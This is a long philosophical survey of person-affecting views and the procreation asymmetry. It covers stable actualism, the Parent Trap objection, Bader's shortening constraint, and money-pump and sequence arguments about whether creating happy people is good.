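An actualist who adds this requirement gets both halves of the procreation asymmetry. If the couple create a child with a welfare of −50, she exists and her welfare counts, so actualism implies that they should have created no one. Creating her therefore fails the requirement and is wrong, even if they never do it. If they create no one instead of a happy child, no child exists on whose behalf anyone could object, so that choice meets the requirement. Creating the happy child also meets it.

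### Permissions that vanish when used

C(*c*) is the set of options that are permissible if the chooser takes *c*. An option *a* is elusively permissible if, for some other option *b*, it belongs to C(*b*) but not to C(*a*), and attractively permissible if it belongs to C(*a*) but not to C(*b*). Strong actualism allows both kinds of permission, but Spencer allows only the attractive kind.

Spencer's argument rests on a principle he calls Stability, which is that a fact that makes an option permissible would still hold if the chooser took that option. He adds that such a fact guarantees that the option is permissible. Suppose some fact makes it permissible to create a certain child. By Stability, the fact would still hold if the couple created her, and since it guarantees the permission, creating her would still be permissible. So a permission that rests on a fact cannot be elusive. Spencer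 dismisses permissions that rest on no fact, because nothing would explain why they depended on the couple's choice.

Strong actualism violates Stability when the child would be miserable. Creating her is permissible because no actual person would be worse off for it, but this stops being true as soon as she exists.

Spencer supports the principle with examples about belief. In one, someone who has always been straightforward with people may have good evidence that she would make a good politician, but her believing this might be strong evidence that she wouldn't. Her evidence supports the belief only while she doesn't hold it, so he thinks the evidence doesn't entitle her to hold it.

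This example is a weaker analogy than it seems, because the belief changes her evidence, whereas creating a child changes whose welfare counts. Someone who thinks, like Cohen, that facts about permissibility need not guide choice directly can also reply that an option may be permissible even if the chooser cannot make use of that permission. Stability will appeal most to people who expect to use a moral theory to decide what to do.

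Stability places no condition on what would be true if the chooser declined an option, so it allows attractive permission. In one of Spencer's examples, a woman chooses between moving to a town and moving to a city. If she moves to the city, she will come to prefer cities, but if she moves to the town, she will be indifferent between the two. Judged by the preferences she will actually have, moving to the town is permissible only if she does it.

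### The rule and two cases

Write M(*c*) for the set of options that have the highest value by the standard that applies if the chooser takes *c*. When the chooser takes *c*, an option *a* stably maximises value if

*a* ∈ M(*c*) and *a* ∈ M(*a*).

An option *a* stably maximises value if it is best for the people who in fact exist and would also be best for the people who would exist if the chooser took it. Spencer's rule is that if any option stably maximises value, all and only the options that do so are permissible. He calls the resulting view stable actualism.

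| Choice | What the couple do | Best by the resulting standard | Stably maximises value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child at −50, or no one | Create the child | No one | No one |
| Child at −50, or no one | Create no one | Either | No one |
| Alice at −50, or Bob at −80 | Create Alice | Bob | Neither |
| Alice at −50, or Bob at −80 | Create Bob | Alice | Neither |

The rule correctly excludes creating the miserable child, whatever the couple do. If they create no one, creating her is among the best options by the standard that then applies, but the rule excludes it because it would not be among the best if they created her.

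When both possible children would be miserable, no option stably maximises value and the rule is silent. Spencer describes two ways to complete it. Hardline actualism counts every option that doesn't stably maximise value as wrong, so the couple act wrongly whichever child they create. Hierarchical actualism tells them to minimise regret when nothing stably maximises value. The regret of an option is the amount by which it falls short of the best option, by the standard that would apply if the chooser took it:

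regret of *a* = (highest value of any option by V_a) − V_a(*a*).

Creating Alice has a regret of 50 and creating Bob has a regret of 80, so the couple ought to create Alice. Spencer thinks both completions are better than strong actualism, but he is not sure that any completion is plausible overall.

Hierarchical actualism also handles the woman who would gain 1 unit from having a child at −50. Staying childless has a regret of 1 and having the child a regret of 49, so she should stay childless. But suppose she would gain 30 units. Staying childless then has a regret of 30, because she has missed out on 30 units and the standard counts only her. Having the child has a regret of 50 − 30 = 20. If welfare simply adds up, hierarchical actualism requires her to have the child, even though the child's misery is greater than her gain. It requires this whenever the misery is more than the gain but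 less than twice the gain.

### Gladness and regret

Spencer also appeals to how people should feel about their choices afterwards. A couple who have created a happy child should be glad they did, while a couple who have created no one have no reason to be glad or to regret it. If the child would have been miserable, creating her looks like a mistake in retrospect whether or not they did it. Spencer holds that an option is permissible exactly when it looks worth choosing in retrospect.

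In *Stable Actualism and Asymmetries of Regret*, a blog post about Spencer's paper, Richard Yetter Chappell (2021) reads the requirement as a ban on choices we can predict we should regret. He applies it to a view weaker than actualism. On that view, we may give extra weight to people who will exist whatever we choose, but possible people still count for something.

Suppose a couple give a possible happy child's interests less weight because she isn't actual, and therefore don't create her. She never exists, so their reason still holds. If they discount a miserable child's interest in not existing and therefore create her, she becomes actual, and that reason no longer holds. Chappell concludes that one can coherently discount an interest in having a good life but not an interest in avoiding a bad one. When every option is regrettable, he prefers the hierarchical actualist approach of minimising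 the regret.

He does not accept the procreation asymmetry in its full form. He thinks that if creating a happy child really required no sacrifice, it would be wrong not to create her, because her life would be a reason to create her and there would be no reason not to.

The two also disagree about a couple who can create either a child with a welfare of 50 or a different child with 40. On stable actualism, whichever child they create is the one they ought to have created. Spencer defends this by dividing the choice in two. By the asymmetry, the couple may decline to create the happier child, and they may create the less happy one. If these are separate decisions, it seems they may do both. Taking away the options of having both or neither should not make this wrong, so they may also create the less happy child when they have to choose between the two. He considers the principles behind these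 steps plausible but not beyond doubt. Chappell denies that the couple may decline to create the happier child when creating that child would require no sacrifice.

Chappell agrees that the couple should be glad afterwards whichever child they create, but he thinks this reflects attachments they formed later and doesn't make the choice right. Suppose their partiality halves the weight of anyone whose existence still depends on their decision. Beforehand, the children count for 25 and 20, so the couple should create the happier one. If they create the other, she then counts for 40 and the child they didn't create still counts for 25, so they are glad they created her.

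In a comment under the post, Spencer objected that he could not see why a difference in time should change the ranking. Chappell replied that the couple have to treat which child will exist as an open question while they are deciding, and that this is what matters, rather than the date itself.

In that example the change of ranking does no damage, because the couple cannot exchange one child for the other. Such a change can matter when parents still have a choice to make after the birth. In Broome's example, the first child has 5 without a sibling. With one, the children have either 6 and 1 or 4 each. If the second child gets half weight before birth, the unequal division scores 6.5, the equal one 6 and having no second child 5. After the birth, the equal division leads by 8 to 7. Presentism led to the same reversal, but the effect here is milder. Presentist parents who looked ahead stopped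 at one child, whereas these parents, foreseeing the equal division, would compare its 6 with 5 and have the second. Chappell's ban on regrettable discounting could prevent the reversal, but only if it covered a child's interest in a larger share as well as her interest in avoiding misery.

### The Parent Trap

*The Parent Trap*, by Tim Campbell and Patrick Kaczmarek, contains the main objection to all these forms of actualism. Wilma has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable, but having a child would meet her emotional needs. If she took a cure before conceiving, her daughter Pebbles would have a happy life, but the cure would leave Wilma much worse off than if she had stayed childless.

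| What Wilma does | Wilma | Pebbles | Total if only Wilma counts | Total if both count | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays childless | 10 | – | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Has Pebbles without the cure | 12 | −1 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Takes the cure and has Pebbles | 2 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 0 |

If Wilma stays childless, only she counts, and she would have been 2 units better off having Pebbles without the cure, so staying childless fails the test. If she has Pebbles without the cure, both of them count, and their total would have been 1 unit higher with the cure, so that choice fails too. Only having Pebbles with the cure passes.

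Strong actualism, weak actualism and both of Spencer's completions therefore imply that Wilma can avoid acting wrongly only by taking the cure and having Pebbles, which leaves her 8 units worse off than staying childless. The total view implies the same, because 12 is the highest total, but the other four theories were supposed to explain why nobody has to create happy people. They would let Wilma stay childless if having Pebbles without the cure were impossible, so under these theories she has a duty to have Pebbles and treat her well only because she could also have her and treat her badly.

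Campbell and Kaczmarek describe a more ordinary case, in which a couple in a poor country would be happier raising a child than remaining childless. The child would be better off if they sent her to relatives in a rich country, but they would miss her and lose the family life they wanted. If she would gain more from moving than they would lose, the theories imply that they must have her and send her away.

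In general, staying childless gives the parent *x*. Having the child on worse terms gives the parent *x* + *i* and the child *y*. Having her on better terms gives the parent *x* − *j* and the child *y* + *k*. Campbell and Kaczmarek give the condition for the trap as *k* > *i* + *j*, meaning the child gains more from the better terms than the parent loses. Strictly, the child's welfare on the better terms must also be at least *j*. Otherwise, even having her on those terms would be worse for the two of them combined than having no child.

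One reply is that Wilma may stay childless because people may give extra weight to their own welfare. But Campbell and Kaczmarek point out that the result is just as hard to accept when someone else makes the decision and only Wilma is made worse off. Broome's example is similar, because the parents decide and their own welfare is the same whatever they do. If they have no second child, only the first counts, and she would have been better off with the unequal division. If they divide unequally, both children count, and the equal division would have been better. The theories therefore require them to have a second child and divide equally, which lowers the first child's welfare from 5 to 4.

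Spencer reaches a similar verdict in a footnote on Roberts's Addition Plus. If creating A and B with 5 each is better than creating A with 11 and B with 1, hierarchical actualism requires the first option, even though A would have had 10 if created alone.

### Two amended theories

The trap arises because, under the theories, Wilma's missed benefit counts against staying childless, even though she could have had it only by wronging Pebbles. Campbell and Kaczmarek construct two new versions of stable actualism that avoid the trap. Both follow Spencer's rule when some option stably maximises value, and they differ only in what they permit when no option does.

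No Dilemmas Actualism permits every option when none stably maximises value. If Wilma stays childless, no option does, so she has done nothing wrong. But the theory also implies that, in that case, having a miserable Pebbles would have been permissible.

No Regrets Actualism is more selective. One option beats another if the other fails its own test and the first is best by the standard used in that test. When no option stably maximises value, the theory permits exactly those options that are beaten by an option that is itself beaten. Having Pebbles without the cure beats staying childless, but taking the cure beats having Pebbles without it. Wilma may therefore stay childless, and she has no reason to regret missing the benefit, because taking it would have been wrong. Having Pebbles without the cure is wrong because taking the cure beats it and nothing beats taking the cure.

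Both theories fail in a much simpler choice, which Campbell and Kaczmarek call Easy Moral Choice. Wilma can stay childless, with a welfare of 10, or have a child, which would give her a welfare of 11 and the child a welfare of −1,000. If only Wilma counts, having the child is better by 1 unit. If both count, staying childless is better by 999. Neither option stably maximises value, so No Dilemmas Actualism permits both. Each option is also beaten by the other, which is itself beaten, so No Regrets Actualism permits both as well. Both verdicts would be the same however low the child's welfare was.

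The amended theories give misery too little weight because their verdicts depend only on whether one option is better than another, not on how much better. Hierarchical actualism does take the size of the difference into account. This gives the right answer in Easy Moral Choice, because 1 is far less than 999, but the wrong answer in Wilma's original choice, because 0 is less than 2.

One could combine the two approaches by applying No Regrets Actualism first and then choosing the option with the least regret from those it permits. Wilma could then stay childless in her original choice and would have to do so in Easy Moral Choice. But the combined theory still requires the woman who would gain 30 units to have a child at −50, because each of her options beats the other and having the child involves less regret. Campbell and Kaczmarek accept that some theory of this kind may succeed, but they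 think its defenders have to produce it.

### When one would want to end the life at every moment

All these theories compare a person's life with a history in which she never exists. Ralf Bader holds in *The asymmetry* that such comparisons make no sense. On his person-affecting view, one history can be better for someone than another only if she exists in both, and any claim that one history is better overall must reduce to claims about what is better for people. Creating a happy child is therefore not better than, worse than, or equally as good as creating no one. This explains why her happiness gives nobody a reason to create her. It also means creating a miserable child is not worse than creating no one, so the reason against it must have another source.

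Bader gets it from a consistency requirement on action. Suppose a life would be miserable throughout, losing 1 unit a year for 50 years. Ending it after 25 years would be better for the person than letting it run its course, ending it after 12.5 years would be better again, and so on. After *n* halvings the life lasts

50/2^*n* years,

which gets closer and closer to zero. Every life in this series is better than the longer ones before it, and the limit of the series is no life at all.

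An agent who can end this life at any moment, and always does so when that would be better, cannot create it. If the life existed at any time after its beginning, ending it would have been better at some earlier time, and the agent would already have ended it. Bader concludes that one should not start something if one ought to stop all of its effects from unfolding. He calls this the shortening consistency constraint.

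A happy life does not break the constraint. Extending it may always be better, but the result is still a life, however long it becomes. The agent can consistently create it or not, and has no reason to choose one over the other.

The argument works only if the life has no first instant. If it had one, the agent could shorten the life to that instant but not eliminate it. Bader replies that misery takes time, so a life that lasted only an instant could not be miserable.

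Lives that start well are harder to deal with. Suppose a life is worth 10 by the age of 20 but goes so badly afterwards that its final value is −30. An agent who could end it at any moment would let it continue until 20, so the argument as it stands gives no reason not to create it. Bader suggests two responses. The first is to weaken the constraint by comparing each shorter version only with the complete life. Every early ending, however close to the beginning, is better than −30, so one should not create the life. The second is to accept that one should be neutral about creating such a life and has reason only not to prolong it past its peak. This would give little help to parents who cannot choose when their child's life ends.

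Because the constraint depends on how much better a shorter life would be, it can also weigh one person's misery against others' gains. Suppose a couple can have twins, one with a welfare of −50 and the other with 20. If welfare builds up evenly, halving the length of both lives would raise the combined total from −30 to −15, and even shorter lives would be better still, so the couple should not have the twins. If the happier twin would have 80, shortening both lives would reduce the total, and having them would be permissible. A happy life can therefore offset a miserable one, even though it is not in itself a reason to create anyone. This avoids the objection that a few bad lives would make an empty world better than a world full of excellent ones. Bader extends the method to risk by comparing the expected values of shorter and longer lives, although he finds it difficult to apply when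 the number of people created is uncertain.

His account also appears to avoid the Parent Trap. He holds that benefits to people who already exist never give a moral reason to create someone, so the 2 units Wilma misses do not count against staying childless. If she has Pebbles, she must take the cure, because the two histories that contain both of them are comparable and the cure gives the higher total.

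In a variant of Wilma's choice, she can stay childless only by first destroying the cure, after which she could still have a miserable Pebbles. Without the cure, the totals are 10 for staying childless and 11 for having Pebbles. If she then had to choose the higher total, she would be permitted at the start to stay childless but would have no permissible way of doing so. Campbell and Kaczmarek answer that defenders of the asymmetry should either accept this or deny one of the verdicts that lead to it. Bader can deny that Wilma has to have Pebbles once the cure is gone. On his account, a large enough benefit to others removes the reason against creating a miserable child but never provides a reason to create one. He therefore lets Wilma stay childless both before and after she destroys the cure. A drawback is that having Pebbles without the cure, which was wrong while the cure was available,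 becomes permissible once Wilma has destroyed it.

### Deriving the asymmetry from dynamic consistency

Takayuki Nakamura (2026), of Kyoto University, proposes to derive the asymmetry from dynamic consistency. The proposal appears in the abstract of a July 2026 conference talk, which describes the result without giving the axioms or a proof. Nakamura evaluates an act both by its outcome and by the situation before the act, which makes it possible to distinguish improving an existing person's life from creating a new happy person. An axiom of dynamic consistency then rules out creating a miserable person, because doing so conflicts with the point of view one would have afterwards, but it permits not creating anyone.

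This axiom has to be stronger than ordinary dynamic consistency, which concerns only future choices. A presentist who is indifferent about creating a miserable child will judge, once the child exists, that it would have been better not to create her, but no later choice can make it the case that she never existed. The axiom would count this change of judgement as an inconsistency only if it covered judgements about past choices, as Chappell's regret does, or about choices that an idealised agent could make, as Bader's constraint does.

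Nakamura also claims that the same mechanism explains the intuitive judgements about choices between creating different people. If one of these is that a couple should create the happier of two possible children, endorsement afterwards cannot be the whole explanation. If the couple create a child with a welfare of 40 instead of one with 50, then when they look back, only the less happy child exists and nobody is worse off for their choice. The framework would need a way to count the happier child's welfare before the choice without also giving the couple a reason to create her when the alternative is to have no child.

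## Sequences of trades that test neutrality about happy lives

In 2022, Rohin Shah argued that someone who is neutral about creating happy people, but wants those who will exist to be happier, can lose money for nothing by taking each offer as it comes.

His example has three histories that differ only in what happens to Alice, who has not been born. In World 1 she never exists, in World 2 she will exist and be slightly happy, and in World 3 she will exist and be very happy. The chooser starts in World 1 and gets three offers:

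1. Receive $0.01 to move from World 1 to World 2.
2. Pay $1.00 to move from World 2 to World 3.
3. Receive $0.01 to move from World 3 back to World 1.

The chooser takes the first trade because adding Alice is neutral and a cent is better than nothing. The second trade costs a dollar, and the chooser takes it because it makes Alice, who is now going to exist, much happier. The chooser takes the third for another cent because removing Alice from the future is also neutral. The chooser is then back in World 1 and $0.98 poorer.

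Broome had already shown that adding a person at 5 and adding her at 100 cannot both be exactly as good as not adding her. Shah's cents turn each of those ties into a strict preference, so the preferences form a cycle, as the job candidate's did.

Giving new lives partial weight reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. In Shah's variant, a life that the chooser could still prevent counts for a tenth of its value, and Alice's life in World 3 is worth 2 units at full weight. The chooser moves to World 2 for free, then gives up 1 unit to reach World 3. Alice's life now counts for only 0.2 units, so the chooser accepts 0.5 units to return to World 1 and ends up with 0.5 units less than at the start.

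In general, let Alice's life be worth *s* in World 2 and *h* in World 3, and let *d* be the weight of a life that is still optional. The chooser will pay up to *ds* for the first move and up to *h* − *s* for the second, and will accept anything above *dh* for the third. A broker who gets the best price each time therefore takes almost

*ds* + (*h* − *s*) − *dh* = (1 − *d*)(*h* − *s*).

If *s* is 0.5, this comes to 1.35 units in the variant. If the two lives differ in value, the loss disappears only when *d* is 1, meaning that new lives count in full.

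### Which trade each rule refuses

Shah was targeting an everyday intuition, and he allowed that philosophers have views that escape the pump. One reply listed four: the three person-affecting rules and harm minimisation. Under harm minimisation, the harm to a person is the amount by which her welfare falls short of what it could have been, and someone who never exists suffers no harm. If all three offers come before Alice's birth and the chooser knows about them, each of the four rules allows the chooser to refuse one of the offers.

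| Rule | Trade refused | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Second | Alice does not exist yet, so her gain does not count |
| Necessitarianism | Second | World 1 is still available, so Alice's existence is not settled |
| Actualism | Third | If the chooser refuses, Alice will exist and her welfare counts |
| Harm minimisation | First | In World 2, Alice would fall far short of what she could have in World 3 |

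Actualism permits the chooser to refuse the third trade but doesn't require it. If the chooser accepts, Alice never exists, so only the cent counts. But an actualist who makes all three trades has still broken the rule, because the dollar spent on the second trade benefited no one who ever lives.

A necessitarian's refusal depends on knowing that the third offer is coming. If World 1 seems permanently unavailable, Alice will exist whatever happens, and the necessitarian pays the dollar. If the broker then unexpectedly reopens World 1, Alice's welfare stops counting and the necessitarian takes the cent. Anyone can lose money through a surprise, so this is weaker evidence of a fault than a foreseeable loss would be. It is still odd that Alice's welfare stops counting because someone has found a way to prevent her from existing.

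For a harm minimiser, whether it is acceptable to create Alice in World 2 depends on whether World 3 is possible. A commenter defended this with the example of a selfish millionaire who accepts $1,000 to have a child and then gives her only what a poor household could afford. This seems bad because the millionaire could easily have given her more, but parents do nothing wrong if they give a child the same start because it is all they have.

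Shah replied that the four rules are less intuitive than the view he was attacking. He had described all of them except actualism to someone new to the subject, who found them ridiculous. This was only one person's reaction, but Shah was writing for newcomers.

### When the second offer comes after the birth

Now suppose the chooser takes the first cent, Alice is born, and only then does the broker offer to make her very happy for a dollar. A presentist now counts her welfare and pays. A necessitarian also pays, because Alice exists in every history that is still possible. Neither has to accept the third trade, since nobody can now arrange for Alice never to have existed, and killing her is not the same as her never having existed.

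The broker can no longer bring them back to where they started, so this is not a money pump. But they end up in World 3 with $0.99 less, an outcome that they ranked below staying in World 1 at the time they took the cent. If they foresee the second offer, they turn down the cent, much as the parents in Broome's example stopped at one child.

One critic found this unreasonable for two reasons. First, if Alice's mother had just gone into labour, a presentist would have to call the hospital to find out whether Alice was worth spending a dollar on yet. Second, a chooser who turns down the cent does so only to avoid an offer that it would later think worth taking. The first objection applies only to presentism, because for a necessitarian Alice starts to count once her existence can't be prevented, which may be months before her birth.

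The sequence is a problem for harm minimisers only if they don't expect the second offer. Not knowing that World 3 will become available, they see nothing wrong with creating Alice in World 2, and then they pay the dollar because she is worse off than she could be. An actualist can take the first two trades without later regret, because Alice exists in the resulting history and her welfare counts throughout.

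Shah accepts that a chooser who looks ahead or settles on a whole plan may avoid the loss. He uses the trades mainly to show that three judgements about histories are inconsistent.

### A hundred people and ten billion more

Tomi Francis has an argument that needs no broker. A hundred people already exist, and ten billion more might.

| History | Welfare of each of the hundred | Welfare of each of the ten billion |
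|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | They do not exist |
| B | 41 | 41 |
| C | 40 | 100 |

B is better than A, because everyone who already exists gains 1 unit and the newcomers all have good lives. C is better than B, because a hundred people lose 1 unit each while ten billion gain 59 each. C is therefore better than A by transitivity, the principle that if one history is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. C differs from A only in having ten billion additional happy people, so adding happy people can make things better.

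Francis's first two steps correspond to Shah's first two trades. Shah completes the circle with the judgement that going back is neutral, while Francis concludes from the first two steps that this judgement is false. The argument doesn't assume that more happiness is always better.

A presentist can reject the second step, because before the ten billion exist, only the hundred count, and they are worse off in C than in B. Strong actualism implies the conclusion, at least when all three histories are available. If the chooser picks A, only the hundred count, and B would have been better for them. If the chooser picks B, everyone counts, and C would have been better. Only C is permitted, so the chooser must create the ten billion, just as Wilma had to have Pebbles.

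A chooser who minimises harm can agree with both of Francis's steps and still treat A and C as equal. The table gives the total harm in each history for each set of options.

| Options | Harm in A | Harm in B | Harm in C | Least harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 0 | – | B |
| B and C | – | 590 billion | 100 | C |
| A and C | 0 | – | 0 | A and C |
| All three | 100 | 590 billion | 100 | A and C |

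The drawback is that the three histories have no single ranking, because how much harm B contains depends on whether C is available. If a broker offers the options two at a time, a harm minimiser who ignores later offers will move from C to A for a small reward, pay to move to B, and pay again to get back to C.

More strangely, this dependence on the options means that an option the chooser must not take can make another one wrong. Adelstein's essay *It's Good To Create Happy People* describes a choice between doing nothing, creating Bob with a welfare of 10, and creating him with a welfare of 1,000 while lowering an existing man's welfare by 3. Creating Bob with 10 seems wrong because a small sacrifice would have given him so much more. Creating him with 1,000 seems wrong to anyone who thinks we should not harm existing people to add happy ones, which leaves only doing nothing. But without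 the third option, creating Bob with 10 would have been permissible.

Harm minimisation gives these verdicts. The three options involve harms of 0, 990 and 3, and removing the third reduces the second's harm to 0. A defender can say that the third option matters because it gives Bob a complaint. But "harm" then means only that someone ends up worse off than they could have been. By that definition, a stranger who receives £10 from someone who could have given £11 has been harmed, though few people would call that harm.

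### Two buttons

In *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, Adelstein (2024) applies similar reasoning to acts, using two buttons. The first creates a happy person who will live for 70 years and gives a 70-year-old stranger an extra year of life. Once it has been pressed, a second button becomes available, which cancels the stranger's extra year before it arrives and lets the new person live to 90. The overall effect of pressing both is to create one happy person who lives to 90.

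The argument has three principles, in which "should" means having most reason to do something and need not imply a duty:

- Generative Improvement: one should press a button that benefits an existing person and creates someone with a good life, even if the second button will then become available.
- Modification Improvement: after that, one should press a second button that cancels the benefit and gives the new person a much larger one.
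- Sequential Desirability: if one should press a series of buttons, one should also press a single button that has the same effects.

It follows that one should press a button that only creates the person who lives to 90, so there is a reason to create happy people.

Defenders of the asymmetry will probably reject Generative Improvement. If they know they will press the second button, they know the stranger will never get the extra year. Pressing the first button will then only lead to a happy person's existence, which they think gives them no reason to press it.

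Adelstein finds this irrational. He imagines someone about to create a baby by pressing a button that would also benefit a stranger. A friend offers to give the baby 20 million times as much benefit if the stranger goes without, and the first person replies that the offer is so good that the baby is no longer worth having. The dialogue is a little unfair to the defender, because the stranger's benefit was the only reason to press the button, and the offer takes that benefit away. The defender need only think that there is no longer a reason to create the baby, not that creating it would be a mistake.

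His other examples are harder to answer. Suppose the first button would give an existing person 10 units of welfare and make the second available, while a weaker button would give that person only 8 without making the second available. A chooser who reasons backwards presses the weaker button, although pressing the first and stopping there would have been better. This is the same kind of waste as the savings couple's annuity. Before pressing the first button, the defender also has to hope that they won't press the second, while agreeing that pressing it will then be right.

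One can also resist the argument at Sequential Desirability, which starts from the claim that one should press the whole series. The first two principles imply only that one should press each button when its turn comes. When the presentist trustee chose *u* and later *y*, each choice was right by its rule at the time, although it never ranked that sequence first. A presentist can therefore accept both buttons and still deny that pressing the pair was ever worthwhile. Someone who gives this reply has to admit that their reasons change during the sequence. If a single button pressed the other two by lowering a paperclip onto them, they would see no reason to press it.

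Adelstein also restates the argument without an agent. The world is better if the first button is pressed than if neither is, and better still if both are. By transitivity, the world is better with the extra happy person than without. Predictions about one's later choices don't answer this version, because nobody is choosing. This version is very close to Francis's argument.

The principles, taken in full, imply more than many people will want to accept. Suppose someone creates a person whose life contains 50 units of happiness and 49.9 of suffering, and then takes on 39 units of suffering to spare that person 40. The second step seems worth taking if the first was. Together, the two steps amount to accepting a loss of 39 units to create someone with a net welfare of 40.1. Adelstein accepts this result, but a defender of the asymmetry may take it as a sign that one of the principles is wrong.

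### Two levers

Some defenders stop ranking histories and treat neutrality only as a claim about what people may do. Elliott Thornley calls this view the Deontic Principle of Neutrality. Francis's argument does not directly refute it, because one can hold that C is better than A and still deny that anyone has to bring C about.

Thornley tests the principle with two levers. Pulling the left lever creates Amy, with a welfare of 1. Bobby will exist with a welfare of 100 unless the chooser pulls the right lever. The chooser decides about the left lever first and cannot reverse that decision. The principle permits pulling the left lever, and it also permits pulling the right one.

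Suppose someone ties the levers together, so that the chooser must pull both or neither. The choice is then between Amy at 1 and Bobby at 100, and many people who accept the principle think the chooser must create Bobby. If so, pulling both levers is wrong when they are tied together and permissible when they are not, although it results in the same people with the same lives in each case.

A defender could say that pulling both is wrong even without the rope. But then what someone may do now depends on what they did long ago. If a woman once decided against having a very happy child, it would be wrong for her to later have a different child whose life would be wonderful but slightly less happy. On a milder version, the pair of decisions is wrong only if the chooser foresaw both at the start. This is more plausible in the woman's case, but two people facing the same decision about the same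 child could still be permitted different things because of what each had once expected.

Spencer avoids the problem by allowing the couple to create the less happy child even in a single choice. He defends this by splitting the choice in two, which is the levers argument in reverse. But on his view, adding an option that is itself wrong can again remove a permission. Suppose the couple could also create both Amy and Bobby with a welfare of 10 each. Creating Amy alone now fails his test, because she could have had 10. Creating both fails too, because their total of 20 is less than Bobby's 100, so only creating Bobby alone passes.

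Francis has a second argument against treating the two children as equally acceptable, at least if that is a claim about which history is better. Suppose Adam already exists. In history A, he has 99 and Eve has 100. In history B, he has 100 and Eve has 99. In history C, he has 99 and a different person, Steve, exists instead of Eve and has 1. A is as good as B, and B is better than C, so A is better than C. A and C differ only in whether the new person is Eve at 100 or Steve at 1.

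### When a happy life and no life cannot be compared

Shah's pump uses a cent to break a tie between a history with a happy Alice and one without her. But the two histories may not be equally good, even though neither is better. The usual analogy is a choice between careers. Someone who cannot say whether life as a doctor or as a lawyer would be better will usually still be unable to say after learning that the lawyer's salary is a dollar higher.

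If Alice's existence is like this, a cent gives the chooser no decisive reason to move from World 1 to World 2 or from World 3 to World 1. The chooser still prefers World 3 to World 2, but the preferences no longer form a cycle.

However, nothing forbids the first and third trades either. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* includes an argument against such incomplete preferences, which leave some options unranked. Suppose a chooser prefers A to A−, which is A with slightly less money, but has no preference between B and either of them. The chooser may swap A for B and then B for A−. If A is remaining childless and B is having a happy child, a couple could agree to both swaps in turn before conceiving, and end up childless with less money.

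Unlike the job candidate, who preferred every swap, the couple merely had no preference against theirs and could have stopped at any time. The loss counts against their preferences only if rational preferences should not even permit a sure loss.

The couple can meet that demand by refusing any option that is worse than one they have already given up. After giving up A, they turn down A−. In Shah's example, a chooser who has left World 1 will not return to it with $0.98 less. Under this rule, the couple never have to take something they like less, because they do not prefer A− to B. The resolute savings couple, by contrast, had to pass up 20 units, as measured by their own later ranking.

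Under this rule, what a couple may choose depends on their past. Suppose two couples are both planning to have a child and both are offered A−. The couple who once had A must refuse, while the couple who never had it may accept. Whether this is objectionable depends on what one thinks preferences are for. If they are meant to guide a whole series of choices, it is unsurprising that earlier choices affect later ones.

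Refusing such offers prevents the loss, but the incomparability causes problems even in a single choice. An added life can cancel out a benefit to existing people, just as it cancelled out a harm in Broome's example of greedy neutrality. To avoid Francis's conclusion, the defender has to say that B is not better than A, although all hundred existing people are better off in B and nobody is worse off.

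A critical range makes it possible to measure this effect. A life within the range leaves the new population incomparable with the old one. One way to make this exact is to say that one population is better than another only if the critical-level sum favours it at every α in the range. For C to be incomparable with A, the range has to extend beyond 100. Suppose it runs from 0 to 120. Moving from A to B then changes the sum by

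100 + 10 billion × (41 − α),

which is positive when α is 0 and negative when α is 120. The two histories are therefore incomparable. For B to be better than A at every level in the range, each of the hundred existing people would have to gain more than 7.9 billion units instead of 1.

Thornley objects that, on critical-range views, adding even a life with nothing good or bad in it can neutralise goodness. With the range above, adding one such life would neutralise any benefit to existing people of up to 120 units. A chapter of the Oxford thesis *Totalism* argues against the view that there is a range of good lives whose addition can never make a population better.

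Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, starts from a different worry about treating new lives as special. Broome compared saving a baby who has just begun to exist with creating one who would begin to exist a little later. Many people think these choices are very different, although the baby's life so far can be arbitrarily short. Kowalczyk extends transitivity from finite to infinite chains of comparisons, and uses this to argue that adding a good life is always good, adding a bad one always bad, and adding a neutral one neutral. A defender of incomparability can accept ordinary transitivity but reject the extension, so the argument depends on Kowalczyk's case that the extension also helps protect choosers from money pumps.

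Ordinarily, two incomparable options stop being incomparable if one of them improves enough. *It's Good To Create Happy People* points out that someone who could not choose between medicine and law would choose law if it came with an enormous salary and 364 days off a year. Similarly, if creating Tim with a welfare of 10 is incomparable with creating nobody, one would expect creating him with a welfare of a trillion to be better. A finite critical range gives this result, but only by giving up neutrality about extremely happy lives. If the range has no upper limit, benefiting existing people and adding a happy person is never better than doing neither, however large the benefit.

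Adelstein uses this to extend his argument to incomparable lives. He needs only two weaker claims. One is that some benefit to an existing person, perhaps a huge one, would make pressing the first button worthwhile. The other is that some still larger benefit to the new person would justify taking the existing person's benefit back.

One way to accept both claims and escape the conclusion is to put a limit on how well any life can go. Suppose nobody's welfare can exceed 100,000, creating someone with welfare of 10,000 is worthwhile only if existing people gain 50,000, and taking that gain back is justified only if the new person gains four times as much. The new person would then have to gain 200,000, which is impossible. Adelstein doubts that anyone would accept such figures in a concrete case. He imagines a first button that creates a supremely happy person and gives an existing person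 70 more happy years, and a second that cancels those years and gives the new person 300. Someone who relies on the limit has to say which button is not worth pressing.

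## Settling the whole plan in advance

If a chooser avoids Shah's pump by comparing complete plans, how good a plan looks may depend on which other plans are available. One defender of person-affecting views used a case about a parent to argue that this dependence is reasonable. The case also answers the complaint that a chooser who turns down Shah's first cent does so only to frustrate its own later choice.

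### A parent with three options

A woman can have no child, have a son and raise him carelessly, or have the same son and raise him with great effort. His life would be good either way. These figures are one way to fill in the case:

| Plan | Woman | Son | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No child | 10 | – | 10 |
| Carelessness | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Effort | 7 | 20 | 27 |

In pairwise choices, carelessness beats no child, because she gains 2 units and nobody is worse off. Effort beats carelessness, because the boy exists either way and the total is 10 units higher. But no child beats effort, because she is 3 units better off and there is no boy to have a complaint, so the three comparisons form a cycle.

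When all three plans are open, the defender chooses having no child. Raising the boy carelessly would be wrong when the woman could raise him well, which rules out that plan, and she prefers having no child to the effort of raising him well. Careless raising still beats having no child when only those two are compared, but choosing no child is worse only for the woman, and the defender regards that loss as her own business.

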